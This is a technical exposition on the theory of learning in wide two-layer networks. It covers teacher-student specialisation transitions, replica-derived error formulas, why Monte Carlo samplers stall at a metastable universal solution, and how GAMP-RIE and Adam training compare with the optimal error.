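ReLU has much less to gain from specialising than tanh(2z), because its higher-degree parts have a variance of only 0.011, so it needs more data before specialising is worthwhile. For ReLU with Gaussian weights, γ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, Barbier and colleagues found in January that the transition occurs at α_sp ≈ 5.54. At that point, the universal solution has an error of 0.018, while the specialised solution has an error of 0.011 according to the January formula. With k = 75 and d = 150, reaching the smaller error requires about 125,000 samples, or 11 per hidden weight.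 For tanh(2z), the transition occurs at 3.5 samples per weight.

### Monte Carlo runs that start at the teacher

Starting a sampler at the teacher's weights shows whether the specialised solution exists and what its error is. If the posterior has a maximum near the teacher, the sampler settles there; otherwise it drifts away and loses its correlation with the teacher. A real learner doesn't know the teacher's weights and couldn't start this way, so these runs test the theory of the optimum but don't measure how hard the optimum is to reach.

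For binary weights, Barbier and colleagues used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which proposes small random changes and accepts or rejects them by their effect on the posterior. They set d = 150, γ = 0.5 and Δ = 1.25 and tried three activations: a quadratic polynomial, the cubic one above, and a sum of a quadratic and a smaller cubic term. Half the error of a single sample, averaged over 16 teachers and data sets, agreed closely with the theory for all three activations in both the universal and specialised phases. The match in the universal phase is informative because the theoretical curve there is the one for Gaussian weights.

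Binary weights with ReLU or ELU activations were harder to test. At Δ = 0.1, the sampler got stuck before reaching equilibrium, even when it started at the teacher. With more label noise, α_sp was too large for Barbier and colleagues' implementation.

For Gaussian weights, all three papers used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which moves all weights together along the gradient of the log-posterior. The January runs covered ReLU with d = 150, γ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, averaged over nine data sets. In May, Barbier and colleagues added tanh(2z) and used ten data sets. In October, they repeated both activations at d = 200 with twelve data sets. The errors followed the theory's specialised solution. In January, however, the group noted small but clear deviations for ReLU near α = 4, and could not tell whether they came from the network's finite size or the formula.

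The overlaps are a more detailed test than the error. In one ReLU run with d = 200, equal readouts and α = 1, the sampler started at the teacher, where every overlap is at its maximum. Barbier and colleagues observed that R₃, R₄ and R₅ fell to zero, so the student lost its alignment with the teacher's individual neurons. R₂ settled at the value the universal solution predicts, so the student retained the quadratic part. In a run at α = 3 with Gaussian readouts, for which some neurons specialise earlier, the higher overlaps stayed positive and matched the theory.

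Barbier and colleagues did a similar pair of runs at Δ = 1.25, using an activation with linear, quadratic and cubic terms. The weight overlap vanished at α = 0.5 but remained nonzero at α = 5, where R_ℓ equalled q^ℓ for ℓ ≥ 3 throughout the run. This equality directly supports reducing the infinitely many overlaps to two.

These runs barely test α_sp. A sampler that starts at the teacher stays in the specialised solution even where that solution is only metastable, as Barbier and colleagues note of their own runs. The runs can therefore confirm the error of each solution and the point where the specialised one first appears. Which solution has more posterior mass depends on the difference between their free entropies, and the evidence for that difference comes from the formula.

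### How exact is the theory?

No one has proved the theory for general activations. Its central assumption is that, for a random test input, the outputs of the teacher and of several posterior samples are jointly Gaussian. Barbier and colleagues tested this for ReLU with d = 300, γ = 0.5, α = 3 and Δ = 0.1. The teacher's outputs had the predicted bell shape, and so did the component of the student's outputs that is uncorrelated with the teacher's. The moment-generating function of the teacher's and student's outputs, which involves all their joint moments, differed from the Gaussian prediction by 1.5 per cent on average over a grid of arguments.

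The assumption also implies that the inputs matter only through their covariance. The group checked this with MNIST handwritten digits, shrunk to 12 × 12 pixels, and labels from a random tanh(2z) network. Predictions based on the covariance alone agreed with runs started at the teacher, except at small α. The discrepancy there probably arose because the image covariance has a few very large eigenvalues, while the theory accounts only for the bulk of the eigenvalues.

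The rest of the derivation uses the replica method, which averages the logarithm of the posterior's normalising constant Z by averaging Zˢ for whole numbers s and then letting s go to zero. Averaging Zˢ amounts to studying s students that share the same data. The derivation assumes that these students are all equivalent, which is known to be correct in Bayes-optimal problems of this general type. Handling the matrix WᵀW is more delicate, because its exact distribution, given the overlaps between the students' weights, is intractable. Barbier and colleagues replace it with a simpler distribution that keeps the typical correlations between the matrix entries and has the right average overlap between two students.

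This replacement is the main improvement over the January comparison. The January formula for the specialised solution treated the matrix entries as independent Gaussian numbers, which amounts to replacing M(x) with 1/(1 + x). This is a poor approximation for γ = 0.5, where M(1) is about 0.40 but 1/(1 + x) gives 0.50. The formula for the universal solution already used the correct M(x), so the two free entropies were not equally accurate.

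For activations without a quadratic part, D is absent and the January formula coincides with the later one. Nguyen and Barbier also recover this result without replicas. They analyze how the posterior changes when one neuron is left out, which reduces the network to a set of single-neuron problems coupled through the total error. Their argument is still heuristic. It assumes that each student neuron overlaps noticeably with at most one teacher neuron, which they prove for equal readouts, and that this overlap does not fluctuate, which they do not prove. The agreement is good evidence for transitions such as the one at 1.76 for tanh(2z), but Nguyen and Barbier also worked on the replica derivation, and the two derivations share some assumptions.

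The formula has a known flaw when the activation has a quadratic part. For the purely quadratic activation with Gaussian weights, Xu and colleagues' theorem gives the exact free entropy, and the student never specialises, so the weight overlap should be zero. Barbier and colleagues found that their formula is correctly maximal at zero overlap for γ of about 1 or more, but at a positive overlap for small γ. They report that the predicted free entropy is still within about one per cent of the true value, and that forcing the overlap to zero recovers the exact solution. The formula is very flat as a function of the overlap, so they could not rule out that numerical errors in M(x) shift the maximum. They wrote in May that "we do not expect these formulas to be exact", but in October they conjectured that the theory is exact in some cases.

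Expanding the formula for small q suggests that numerical error is not the whole explanation. Aligning the weights costs γq²/4α through C. It also saves q₂q²/4α through D, because aligned weights already account for part of the quadratic agreement. The net change is

Φ(q) − Φ(0) ≈ (q²/4α)(q₂ − γ)

which is positive once q₂ exceeds γ. This can happen only for γ below 1, in line with what the group observed. The true free entropy of the quadratic network cannot increase in this way, so the replacement distribution seems to overstate the saving.

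The expansion does not involve the higher-degree parts, so it also applies to ReLU. At γ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, q₂ passes 0.5 near α = 0.65, and above that the formula gives a small positive overlap. At α = 1 this overlap is below 0.2 and changes the predicted error by less than 0.001, so it barely affects the learning curves. The location of the transition is more sensitive, because the two free entropies cross at a shallow angle. Near α = 5.5 their difference changes by only about 0.0055 per unit of α, so a one per cent error (0.004) in either one moves the crossing by about 0.7.

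At α = 5.54, the later formula already puts the specialised solution ahead by about 0.006 per sample, so it places the ReLU transition at a smaller α. An earlier transition would be compatible with the deviations near α = 4 in the January runs. But the 0.006 lead is not much larger than the formula's known error in the quadratic case, so the theory does not yet give a precise α_sp for ReLU at this width.

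## Why Monte Carlo sampling gets stuck

A chain started at the teacher's weights shows which solutions the posterior contains, but a real learner has to start from random weights. From there, Monte Carlo samplers tend to reach the universal solution quickly and then stay near it for a long time, even at sample rates where the specialised solution has almost all of the posterior mass. With ±1 weights and little label noise, they can stall before reaching even the universal solution.

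### Two samplers

For weights of ±1, Barbier and colleagues used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. At each step it proposes a weight matrix W′ slightly different from the current one, W, and computes the ratio P(W′ | D)/P(W | D), in which the unknown constant Z(D) cancels. If the ratio is above one, the chain moves to W′. If not, it moves with a probability equal to the ratio and otherwise stays at W.

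Suppose W′ is half as probable as W. The chain then accepts a move from W to W′ half the time and the return move every time. In a large collection of chains distributed like the posterior, twice as many are at W as at W′, so equal numbers move in each direction and the distribution stays the same. Since a chain can eventually get from any weight matrix to any other, its distribution approaches the posterior from every starting point.

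Gaussian weights vary continuously, which allows longer moves. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the weights as the position of a particle and −ln P(W | D) as the height of a landscape. It gives the particle a random push and follows its motion for several small time steps, during which the slope of the landscape steers all kd weights at once. It then accepts or rejects the end point.

In their October experiments, Barbier and colleagues used ten time steps per move in one implementation. In another, they extended each path until it began to turn back, up to a limit of 127 or 255 steps. Every time step requires a gradient on all the data. For d = 200, γ = 0.5 and α = 3, there are 120,000 samples and 20,000 weights, so each gradient takes at least 2.4 billion multiplications. This number grows as d⁴, so most of the experiments use only 100 to 200 inputs.

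### How a barrier delays a chain

A chain that changes the weights a little at a time has to pass through the weights between two solutions to get from one to the other. If those weights have very little posterior mass, the chain will rarely visit them. A short calculation turns this into a bound on the escape time.

Let A be the weights that belong to the metastable state, and let B be a band of weights that every chain has to cross on its way out. Write P(A) and P(B) for their posterior masses. Suppose that the chain starts from a random draw from the posterior within A. Its starting distribution is nowhere larger than the posterior divided by P(A). The chain's rules preserve the posterior, so this stays true at every later step, and the chance of finding the chain in B at any given step is at most P(B)/P(A). Adding up the steps gives

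probability of escape within T steps ≤ T · P(B)/P(A)

Escaping therefore typically takes at least on the order of P(A)/P(B) steps. If the free entropy dips by δ per input dimension on the way, this ratio is exp(δd). The bound applies to any sampler whose moves are too short to jump over the band, however it chooses them.

For the network with activation tanh(2z) and equal readouts, with γ = 0.5, Δ = 0.1 and α = 2.5, the formula for Φ(q) dips by 0.0014 per sample before it rises towards the specialised solution. With d = 200 there are 100,000 samples, so the mass at the bottom of the dip is smaller than where the dip begins by a factor of about exp(136), and no chain would ever cross it.

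However, this formula describes all the neurons gaining overlap together, and they can also specialise one at a time. Suppose that one student neuron has overlap q with a teacher neuron while all the others have none. The logarithm of the posterior mass then changes by d times

½[s·G(q) + q + ln(1 − q)], with s = α/(γ(Δ + H))

where s is the signal-to-noise ratio that a neuron faces while all the others are unknown. In this example s is 24.6. The expression dips by only 0.0069, near q = 0.29, and becomes positive at high overlap. Once one neuron has specialised, the error is slightly smaller and the next neuron faces a better signal-to-noise ratio. The barrier is therefore proportional to d and not to d², which agrees with the finding of Barbier and colleagues that escape times grow exponentially with d.

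For large s the dip is about 1/(3s²μ₃⁴). With more data it shrinks as 1/α², but it becomes negligible only when α is of order √d, which means a sample size of order d^{5/2}. The barrier is much higher near the specialisation transition. A single neuron can specialise on its own only if s exceeds about 19, which requires α ≈ 1.93, while the specialised solution becomes dominant at α_sp ≈ 1.76. Between these two values, a sizeable fraction of the neurons would have to specialise together for the change to be favourable, which suggests a barrier of order d².

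These estimates are as heuristic as the formula behind them, and they are weak at realistic sizes. Any of the k student neurons may be the first to match any of the k teacher neurons, so the bound on the escape time at α = 2.5 is exp(0.0069d)/k². This is about 10⁸ steps for d = 5,000, but less than one step for d = 1,000. The calculation supports exponential growth for very large networks, but it doesn't explain why a chain with d = 200 takes so long to escape.

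### Three sources of excess error

A sampler's test error can exceed the Bayes-optimal error because the experimenter used one sample instead of an average, because the chain is in a metastable state, or because the chain froze before settling into even that state. These causes have different remedies.

The tanh(2z) example at α = 2.5 shows how the first two combine:

| State of the chain | Error of one sample | Error of an average over many samples |
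|---|---|---|
| universal solution | 0.206 | 0.103 |
| specialised solution | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Averaging samples moves the error from left to right in the table, but it does not help a chain move from the upper row to the lower one, because all the samples come from the same metastable state. A single sample from the universal solution is worse than a purely linear predictor, which has an error of 0.103 here, because the sample's non-linear part is unrelated to the teacher's and only adds error.

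Barbier and colleagues tested how averaging affects the error for a ReLU teacher with d = 200, k = 100, α = 4, Δ = 0.03 and equal readouts. They ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo from random weights and averaged the outputs of s samples. The errors levelled off at (s + 1)/s times the universal error, as the theory predicts for a chain confined to the universal solution.

That rule assumes that the teacher is interchangeable with a posterior sample, which is guaranteed only at equilibrium. To test this assumption in the metastable state, the group ran two independent chains on the same data, for a ReLU teacher with d = 150, α = 5, Δ = 0.1 and equal readouts. They compared the mean squared difference between the two chains' outputs with that between one chain's outputs and the teacher's. After enough steps the two were equal, whether the chains started at the teacher or at random. The metastable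 state behaves like equilibrium in this respect, so halving the error of a single sample is justified there. Before a chain reaches the plateau, half its error is only a rough proxy.

### Gaussian weights: stopping at the universal solution

In their January experiments on ReLU networks with equal readouts, Barbier and colleagues also ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Chains started from random weights followed the universal curve, and only chains started from the teacher's weights reached the specialised solution.

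Below α_sp the universal solution is the correct answer, so a chain that stays there is not stuck. Because the value of α_sp for ReLU with equal readouts is uncertain, these runs do not show at which sample rates the random starts missed a better solution.

The October runs are more informative because they follow the error over time at several input dimensions. Both teachers had γ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, and Barbier and colleagues averaged over ten data sets:

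- a ReLU teacher at α = 3, with readouts that take the four values ±1.34 and ±0.45 equally often,
- a tanh(2z) teacher at α = 2.5, with equal readouts.

In both cases the halved error fell quickly at first. In the larger networks it then abruptly levelled off at the universal value (0.103 for tanh(2z)) before drifting very slowly towards the specialised value. Convergence slowed exactly where the curves crossed the universal error, and more strongly for larger d. Since the theory predicts the height of this plateau without fitted parameters, the universal solution is very probably what slows the chains.

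The tanh(2z) run is the clearer of the two. Its sample rate is well above the predicted transition at 1.76, a value that two derivations give, and the specialised error of 0.03 is far below the plateau, so this chain was stuck at a worse solution.

The slow drift at the end, in which chains started at random move to the specialised solution by themselves, supports the prediction that this solution has most of the posterior mass at these sample rates. If the universal solution had most of the mass, chains would rarely leave it and would soon return. A chain that starts at the teacher does not provide this evidence. Measuring how much the specialised solution dominates would require a much longer run with moves in both directions.

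The group also ran the sampler with the wrong prior, assuming Gaussian weights for the student when the teacher's weights were ±1. The chains again approached the universal solution quickly and plateaued there. This fits the theory, in which the universal solution does not depend on the distribution of the hidden weights.

### How fast the escape time grows

One network size can't show whether escape takes exponential time. Suppose a chain needs 1,000 steps to leave the plateau at d = 100 and 10,000 steps at d = 200. An exponential law and a power law both fit these two numbers. At d = 300 their predictions, 100,000 and about 38,000 steps, still differ only by a factor of 2.6. At d = 1,000 the exponential law predicts 10¹² steps and the power law about two million. An escape at d = 150 is therefore no evidence against a hard phase, and a long plateau at d = 200 is not enough to establish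 one.

Barbier and colleagues measured the growth in a separate experiment with a different activation, the sum of a quadratic and a cubic term,

σ(z) = (z² − 1)/√2 + (z³ − 3z)/6

with γ = 0.5, Δ = 0.1 and α = 1. Each chain started from random weights and made 4,000 moves for equal readouts, or 2,000 for readouts of ±1 or Gaussian readouts. The group did not time the escape by the test error, since half the error of one sample is unreliable while a chain is moving. They recorded when the overlap q₂ between the quadratic parts of student and teacher passed a threshold. For equal readouts, the universal solution has q₂ = 0.883 and the specialised solution 0.941, and the three thresholds were 0.903, 0.906 and 0.909. All three lie above what a chain can reach without specialising.

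They then fitted the escape times against the input dimension d with an exponential, exp(ad + b), and a power law, adᵇ. They measured the quality of each fit by χ², the sum of the squared deviations in units of the error bars, so a smaller value means a better fit.

| Readouts | χ² of the exponential fit | χ² of the power-law fit |
|---|---|---|
| all equal | 1.1 to 2.2 | 6.4 to 8.0 |
| ±1 | 1.7 to 2.1 | 7.7 to 8.6 |
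| Gaussian | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.6 |

Each range covers the three thresholds. Both laws have two free parameters, so we can compare their χ² values directly. The exponential law fits better at every threshold when the readouts are equal or ±1. If the errors are Gaussian, a χ² difference of 5 to 7 means the data are roughly 14 to 31 times more probable under the exponential law. For Gaussian readouts, neither law is clearly better.

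This is moderate evidence. The three thresholds use the same chains, so they are not independent tests, and each point averages over only ten data sets. The input dimensions are also so small that it is hard to exclude a power law with a large exponent. The theory's value of α_sp for this activation and equal readouts changed from 0.79 in January to 0.26 in October, but the choice of α = 1 is safe because it is above both.

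The chains that escaped settled at values of q₂ about one per cent away from those the theory predicts. The group could not tell whether the discrepancy comes from the finite size of the networks or from an effect that the theory leaves out.

The ReLU and tanh(2z) runs with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo have no comparable fits. For these runs, the claim of exponential growth is based on plateaus that visibly lengthen with d and on the fits for the polynomial activation.

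### Binary weights: freezing above the universal solution

With weights of ±1, a chain can get stuck at an error that matches no solution of the theory. Barbier and colleagues ran Metropolis–Hastings from random weights for ReLU and ELU teachers with d = 150, γ = 0.5, Δ = 0.1 and equal readouts, using 16 data sets. Over part of the range of sample rates, the error stayed above the universal curve, which GAMP-RIE reached on the same problem.

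The excess cannot come from a failure to average, because the group calculated the error of the averaged prediction. They used the overlaps between samples and the overlaps between samples and the teacher, without assuming that the two kinds of overlap agree. The two differed, so the teacher was no longer interchangeable with a sample from the chain. This distinguishes the frozen chains from those on the universal plateau, where the identity holds.

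Physicists call this behaviour glassy. In a glass, configurations split into an enormous number of separate groups, and a slow process stays in whichever group it enters. Barbier and colleagues attribute the chains' failure to equilibrate to glassiness, although in one place they call the region only "possibly glassy".

Even chains that started at the teacher remained stuck without reaching equilibrium, and the cost of changing a single weight suggests why. Flipping one weight of the teacher changes the network's output on an input x by about 2xⱼσ′(z)/√(kd), where z is the input of the affected neuron. Squaring this and adding it up over all n samples shows that the logarithm of the posterior falls on average by

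c = 2(α/γ)·E[σ′(z)²]/Δ

Label noise makes the actual change fluctuate around −c with variance 2c, so a few flips improve the fit by chance. Under the Metropolis–Hastings rule, the average acceptance probability is twice the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds √(c/2). For ReLU, E[σ′(z)²] is ½, which gives c = α/(γΔ).

| Activation | Δ | α | Cost c of one flip | Flips accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
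| ReLU | 0.1 | 1 | 20 | 0.16% |
| ReLU | 0.1 | 2.5 | 50 | 0.00006% |
| ReLU | 1.25 | 1 | 1.6 | 37% |
| (z² − 1)/√2 | 1.25 | 1 | 6.4 | 7% |
| (z³ − 3z)/√6 | 1.25 | 1 | 9.6 | 3% |

The teacher is a draw from the posterior, so these percentages also hold for typical posterior samples. With d = 150 and k = 75, the network has 11,250 weights. For ReLU with Δ = 0.1 and α = 2.5, a chain that tries each weight once per round accepts only about one flip every 155 rounds.

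A low acceptance rate is a serious problem in the universal phase because the posterior spreads over a vast number of weight matrices that have almost nothing in common with the teacher. A chain that starts at the teacher has to travel far to reach equilibrium, and it hardly moves if the acceptance probability of nearly every step is reduced by a factor of exp(20). A low acceptance rate does no harm if the posterior is concentrated on a small set of weights around the teacher.

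Gaussian weights avoid this at the same noise level because they can change by small amounts. Moving one weight by ε lowers the log-posterior by only cε²/4, which is about 1 for c = 20 and ε = 0.45. This may be why Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reaches the universal solution at Δ = 0.1 while Metropolis–Hastings does not, although the two samplers also differ in how they choose their moves.

The polynomial activations with Δ = 1.25 are an intermediate case. Chains that started at the teacher reached equilibrium, but some sample rates required up to 500 times as many steps as others. Simulations with binary weights never showed specialisation when they started from random weights. More noise thus removes the freezing but not the barrier between the universal and specialised solutions.

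The two failures look different in a plot of error against time. A chain that has settled into a stable or metastable state still moves, so its error fluctuates around a constant value, while the error of a frozen chain stops changing.

### Sampling and message passing in other problems

Sampling also does worse than message passing in several older inference problems. *Disordered Systems Insights on Computational Hardness* (2022), a review, reports that Monte Carlo chains and methods based on noisy gradients perform considerably worse than AMP when a hard phase is present. Glassy states stop these methods before they reach the point where the uninformative solution disappears, whereas AMP is not affected and succeeds up to that point. Statistical physicists had initially assumed that glassy states would stop every algorithm in this way.

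Langevin dynamics is gradient descent on the negative log-posterior with added random noise. The review gives two clear examples of it getting stuck. One is phase retrieval, the single-neuron problem with labels |z|. The other is the mixed spiked matrix-tensor model, where the learner has to find a hidden vector from noisy products of pairs and larger groups of its entries. Monte Carlo also does worse than message passing in the stochastic block model, where the task is to find hidden communities in a random graph, although researchers had conjectured that it would do as well.

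*Glassy nature of the hard phase in inference problems* (2018) finds that the metastable state in the hard phase consists of exponentially many separate states, and that this fragmentation extends to noise levels outside the hard phase. A sampler can therefore fail even where AMP succeeds. AMP is not trapped in the same way because it tracks an average for each unknown rather than a single configuration.

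According to the paper, this picture should hold wherever a hard phase comes from a discontinuous transition. The wide network with binary weights and low noise fits this expectation, but the same network with Gaussian weights fits it less well. Its metastable state passes the interchangeability test, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reaches the full accuracy of the universal solution there. Signs of glassiness might appear in larger networks or longer runs, but the existing experiments show none.

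Some posteriors on which Monte Carlo chains get stuck are still easy to sample with other methods. *Sampling with flows, diffusion and autoregressive neural networks* (2023) studies samplers that build a configuration gradually. An autoregressive sampler draws one unknown at a time, given the data and the values it has already drawn. A diffusion sampler starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. At each step, both need only posterior averages, which message passing can compute in large random problems.

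The paper's example is a hidden vector with many zero entries, which the learner observes through a noisy matrix of products of its entries. At some noise levels, glassy states hinder local chains, but the gradual samplers work well. The gradual samplers fail only if they pass through a hard phase, because message passing computes the wrong averages there. For the wide tanh(2z) network above α_sp, this happens at the first step, since no fast method is known for computing the correct posterior averages.

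### When sampling is easy

The posterior of a wide network can be easy to sample. When the number of samples is proportional to d, Cui and colleagues' Monte Carlo runs with a million hidden weights agreed with the predicted optimum. This is plausible because changing one weight lowers the log posterior by an amount generally proportional to n/(kd), the number of samples per hidden weight. With d = k = 1000 and 2,000 samples, this ratio is 0.002. For ReLU and Δ = 0.1, flipping a ±1 weight would then lower the log posterior by about 0.02, and the chain would accept nearly every proposal. The data constrain a few combinations of the weights, and the prior determines almost everything else.

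The quadratic network with Gaussian weights is easy to sample for a different reason. There are as many samples as weights, up to a constant factor, so the data constrain the weights strongly. But the theory predicts only one solution, so a chain has no second one to get trapped in. Sampling becomes hard when there are many samples per weight and either two competing solutions or a prior that allows only large steps.

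### Tempering and annealing

Annealing and parallel tempering are the usual remedies for a stuck chain. Both make the posterior flatter by treating the labels as noisier than they are. Annealing starts with a high assumed noise level and slowly lowers it to the true one. Parallel tempering runs chains at several noise levels side by side and occasionally swaps weights between them. Barbier and colleagues list neither method in their sampler settings, so their experiments do not show how much either would help.

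Frozen binary chains might get closer to the universal solution if they start at a high assumed noise level, where they can move freely, and the noise is then lowered to its true level. The penalty for flipping a weight is inversely proportional to the assumed noise. When the labels also have the higher noise level, raising Δ from 0.1 to 1.25 increases the acceptance rate for ReLU at α = 1 from 0.16 per cent to 37 per cent.

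Annealing the noise does not remove the barrier to specialisation when the activation has no quadratic part. The universal solution is then a local maximum at every noise level, just as it is at every sample rate. An annealed chain starts at this solution, because it is the only one at high noise, and nothing pushes the chain out as the noise falls.

Higher noise makes the barrier deeper, because the dip is roughly proportional to (Δ + H)². The barrier is therefore easiest to cross at the lowest noise level, where an ordinary chain already runs. For tanh(2z) at α = 2.5, the dip per input dimension would be 0.0069 at Δ = 0.1 and 0.0013 without label noise. Some dip remains even without label noise because the unlearned parts of the teacher's function still act as noise. Adding the training samples gradually has the same problem. So tempering could plausibly stop binary chains from freezing,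 but the theory gives no reason to expect that it would make specialisation fast.

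## What polynomial-time methods achieve in the same regime

GAMP-RIE reaches the universal solution in polynomial time for any activation with a quadratic part, even where a Metropolis–Hastings chain gets stuck at a higher error. More data never improve it beyond that solution. For some activations this limit adds almost no error, but for others the algorithm learns nothing. Ordinary training with Adam stops near the same solution, usually with a larger error.

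### GAMP-RIE for other activations

With a quadratic activation, the labels depend on the hidden weights only through the matrix S⁰. For other activations the label is a sum of parts,

y = constant + linear part + quadratic part + higher degrees + label noise

and Barbier and colleagues isolate the quadratic part before they apply the original algorithm:

1. Estimate the constant by the average label and subtract it.
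2. Estimate the linear part by ridge regression of the labels on the inputs, and subtract that too.
3. Divide what remains by μ₂/2, which gives the quadratic part the same scale as in a quadratic network. Run GAMP-RIE on the result to estimate S⁰.
4. For a new input, add up the constant, the estimated linear part and the quadratic part computed from the estimated matrix.

The January version of the algorithm used Monte Carlo sampling in the second step. In October, Barbier and colleagues replaced the sampling with an explicit ridge formula, so every step now takes polynomial time.

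The third step needs a noise level. As in the universal solution, the higher-degree terms count as extra label noise, so the effective noise variance is

Δ + H, with H = Σ_{ℓ≥3} μ_ℓ²/ℓ!

Dividing by μ₂/2 turns this into 4(Δ + H)/μ₂². For ReLU with Δ = 0.1, that is about 2.8, compared with a signal variance of 2. Without label noise it is still 0.28, so a noise-free ReLU teacher is as hard for this algorithm as a moderately noisy quadratic one.

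In finite networks, the linear step has a small error, roughly the variance of the rest of the label times d/n. For a ReLU teacher with d = 150, γ = 0.5, Δ = 0.1 and equal readouts, this gives 0.015 at α = 0.1 and 0.0015 at α = 1. This error may explain why GAMP-RIE deviated from the theoretical curve at small α in the January experiments, a deviation Barbier and colleagues attribute to finite size.

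If the activation has no quadratic part, μ₂ is zero and the third step is impossible. The method then reduces to linear regression.

### Why it follows the universal solution

The recursion for GAMP-RIE on a quadratic network has two equations, one for the noise t in its view of the matrix and one for the error after denoising. Let u be the fraction of the teacher's quadratic part that is still unknown. With the effective noise from above, the equations become

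t = (Δ + H + μ₂²u/2)/(αγμ₂²), then u_new = γF(t)

The sum H + μ₂²u/2 is the test error, because the student has learned the linear part and none of the higher-degree parts. With x = αμ₂²/(Δ + error), the first equation is t = 1/(γx). The algorithm stops when u = γF(1/(γx)) = M(x), which is the equation of the universal solution. Barbier and colleagues derived the same correspondence. The equation had only one solution in all their tests, so the algorithm could not stop at a worse one.

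This recursion does not change at the specialisation transition. Above α_sp, an optimal learner estimates the neurons well enough to predict the higher-degree terms, so it can't treat them as noise. GAMP-RIE never estimates the neurons that well, so the terms remain noise for it at every sample rate.

The argument is not a proof. It relies on the conjecture, also needed in the quadratic case, that the measurement matrices behave like Gaussian ones. It also treats the higher-degree terms as independent of the quadratic part, although they are only uncorrelated with it.

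Simulations support both assumptions. Barbier and colleagues ran the algorithm on the same ±1 teachers with polynomial activations used in their Monte Carlo runs started at the teacher. The errors followed the universal curve both below and above α_sp, as they also did for ReLU and tanh(2z) teachers with Gaussian weights and Δ = 0.1.

For ReLU and ELU teachers with ±1 weights and Δ = 0.1, GAMP-RIE reached the universal error even where the Metropolis–Hastings chain got stuck at a higher error. GAMP-RIE updates a matrix of real numbers, which can change by small amounts, while the chain has to flip whole weights. Low noise only makes GAMP-RIE's measurements more accurate.

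### Why it cannot specialise

The algorithm's prediction is always quadratic in the input. Even with a perfect estimate of S⁰, the prediction would contain no cubic or higher terms, and the error would be H.

Its denoising step also cannot identify individual neurons, because it uses only the distribution of the eigenvalues of S⁰. In large networks this distribution is the same for Gaussian and ±1 weights, so the algorithm handles a ±1 teacher exactly as it would a Gaussian one, for which all rotations of the neurons give the same matrix and are equally plausible.

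Barbier and colleagues doubt that a denoising step that exploits ±1 weights would improve an efficient algorithm, because eigenvalue shrinkage already seems to be the best efficient method for the simpler problem of denoising a matrix built from such weights.

### The error left with unlimited data

As α grows, M(x) tends to zero and the error of GAMP-RIE approaches H. For large α and γ ≤ 1, the behaviour of M(x) found for the quadratic network gives

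error ≈ H + (γ − γ²/2)(Δ + H)/α

The factor (γ − γ²/2)/α is the number of free parameters in S⁰ divided by the number of samples, so the excess over H is the usual error from estimating that many parameters from noisy data. For ReLU with γ = 0.5, α = 5 and Δ = 0.0001, the formula gives 0.0121, close to the 0.01217 that Barbier and colleagues computed from the full equations.

Ridge regression on the products xᵢxⱼ has the same error floor but approaches it more slowly. It does not use the structure of S⁰, so ½ replaces γ − γ²/2. For ReLU with γ = 0.5, Δ = 0.1 and α = 1, its error would be about 0.050, compared with 0.041 for GAMP-RIE.

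The floor varies greatly between activations:

| Activation | Variance without the constant | Floor H | Share never learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| (z² − 1)/√2 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| ELU | 0.619 | 0.005 | 1% |
| ReLU | 0.341 | 0.011 | 3% |
| (z² − 1)/√2 + (z³ − 3z)/6 | 1.167 | 0.167 | 14% |
| tanh(2z) | 0.635 | 0.103 | 16% |
| (z³ − 3z)/√6 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The polynomial in the fourth row has μ₃ = 1, so its floor is 1²/3! = 1/6. The cubic in the last row has μ₃ = √6, so its floor is 6/6 = 1. The cubic has no linear or quadratic part, so GAMP-RIE predicts no better than a constant at any sample size, while the optimal learner has no such floor for either polynomial.

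### What the gap costs

The gap is small for ReLU in absolute terms. At α = 5 and Δ = 0.0001, GAMP-RIE explains 96% of the variance of the teacher's output, while a linear predictor explains 73%. Finding the individual neurons could add at most the remaining 4%.

In relative terms, the gap can be enormous even for ReLU. In the same example, the optimal error is 0.0000112 according to Barbier and colleagues, about 1,100 times smaller than that of GAMP-RIE. A specialised student is limited only by label noise. When the noise is weak, its error is close to

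Δγ/(α − γ)

which is what ordinary least squares would give with kd unknown weights and n samples. The formula gives 0.0000111 in this example. It follows from the theory's equations for activations without a quadratic part, and the agreement suggests that it also works for ReLU. For tanh(2z) it gives the same optimal error, and the floor of 0.103 is then about 9,000 times larger.

The ratio shrinks with more label noise. At Δ = 0.1, the universal error of tanh(2z) at α = 2.5 is only about three times the optimal error, and for ReLU at α = 5.54 the ratio is below two. Whether the computational gap matters in practice therefore depends on the activation, the noise and the accuracy the application needs.

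### Training with Adam

Running GAMP-RIE requires knowing the activation, the noise level and the distribution of the readouts. Most people would instead train the student by gradient descent. Barbier and colleagues did this with Adam, which uses running averages of past gradients to set a separate step size for each weight.

The teachers had Gaussian hidden weights and equal readouts, with γ = 0.5, α = 5 and Δ = 0.0001. These values give ten samples per hidden weight, far above the transition. The student had the same width as the teacher, random initial weights and trainable readouts. Training minimised the mean squared error on the labels, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a quarter of the data in each batch. Weight decay did not qualitatively change the results.

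The test error, averaged over ten data sets, fell quickly and then stayed on a long plateau before it slowly fell again. The height of the plateau depended on the activation:

- For ReLU it was twice the universal error, about 0.024.
- For tanh(2z) it was close to the universal error itself, about 0.103.

GAMP-RIE is thus twice as accurate as the Adam plateau for ReLU but has no advantage for tanh(2z).

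Barbier and colleagues attribute the difference to tanh having no quadratic part. Without specialisation, a tanh student can learn only a linear function, and simple methods such as ridge regression fit noisy linear functions optimally.

The shapes of the two activations suggest how this happens. An unspecialised student has higher-degree terms that are unrelated to the teacher's and add to the error. A tanh student can nearly remove these terms by keeping the inputs of its neurons small, where tanh is almost linear. This lowers the training error, so gradient descent should favour it. A posterior sample cannot do this because the prior fixes the typical size of its weights.

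Rescaling the input of a ReLU neuron only rescales its output, so a ReLU student's higher-degree terms cannot be shrunk relative to its linear and quadratic parts in this way. A student of the teacher's width that reproduces the teacher's quadratic part therefore has higher-degree terms of its own, with a variance of about H. These add to the error of H from the teacher's higher-degree terms, which the student does not learn.

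### Is Adam sampling the posterior?

For ReLU, a single network drawn by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in the metastable state also has twice the universal error. Barbier and colleagues conclude that Adam behaves like an approximate posterior sampler that has not run long enough to leave this state. Maillard and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about gradient descent on noise-free quadratic networks.

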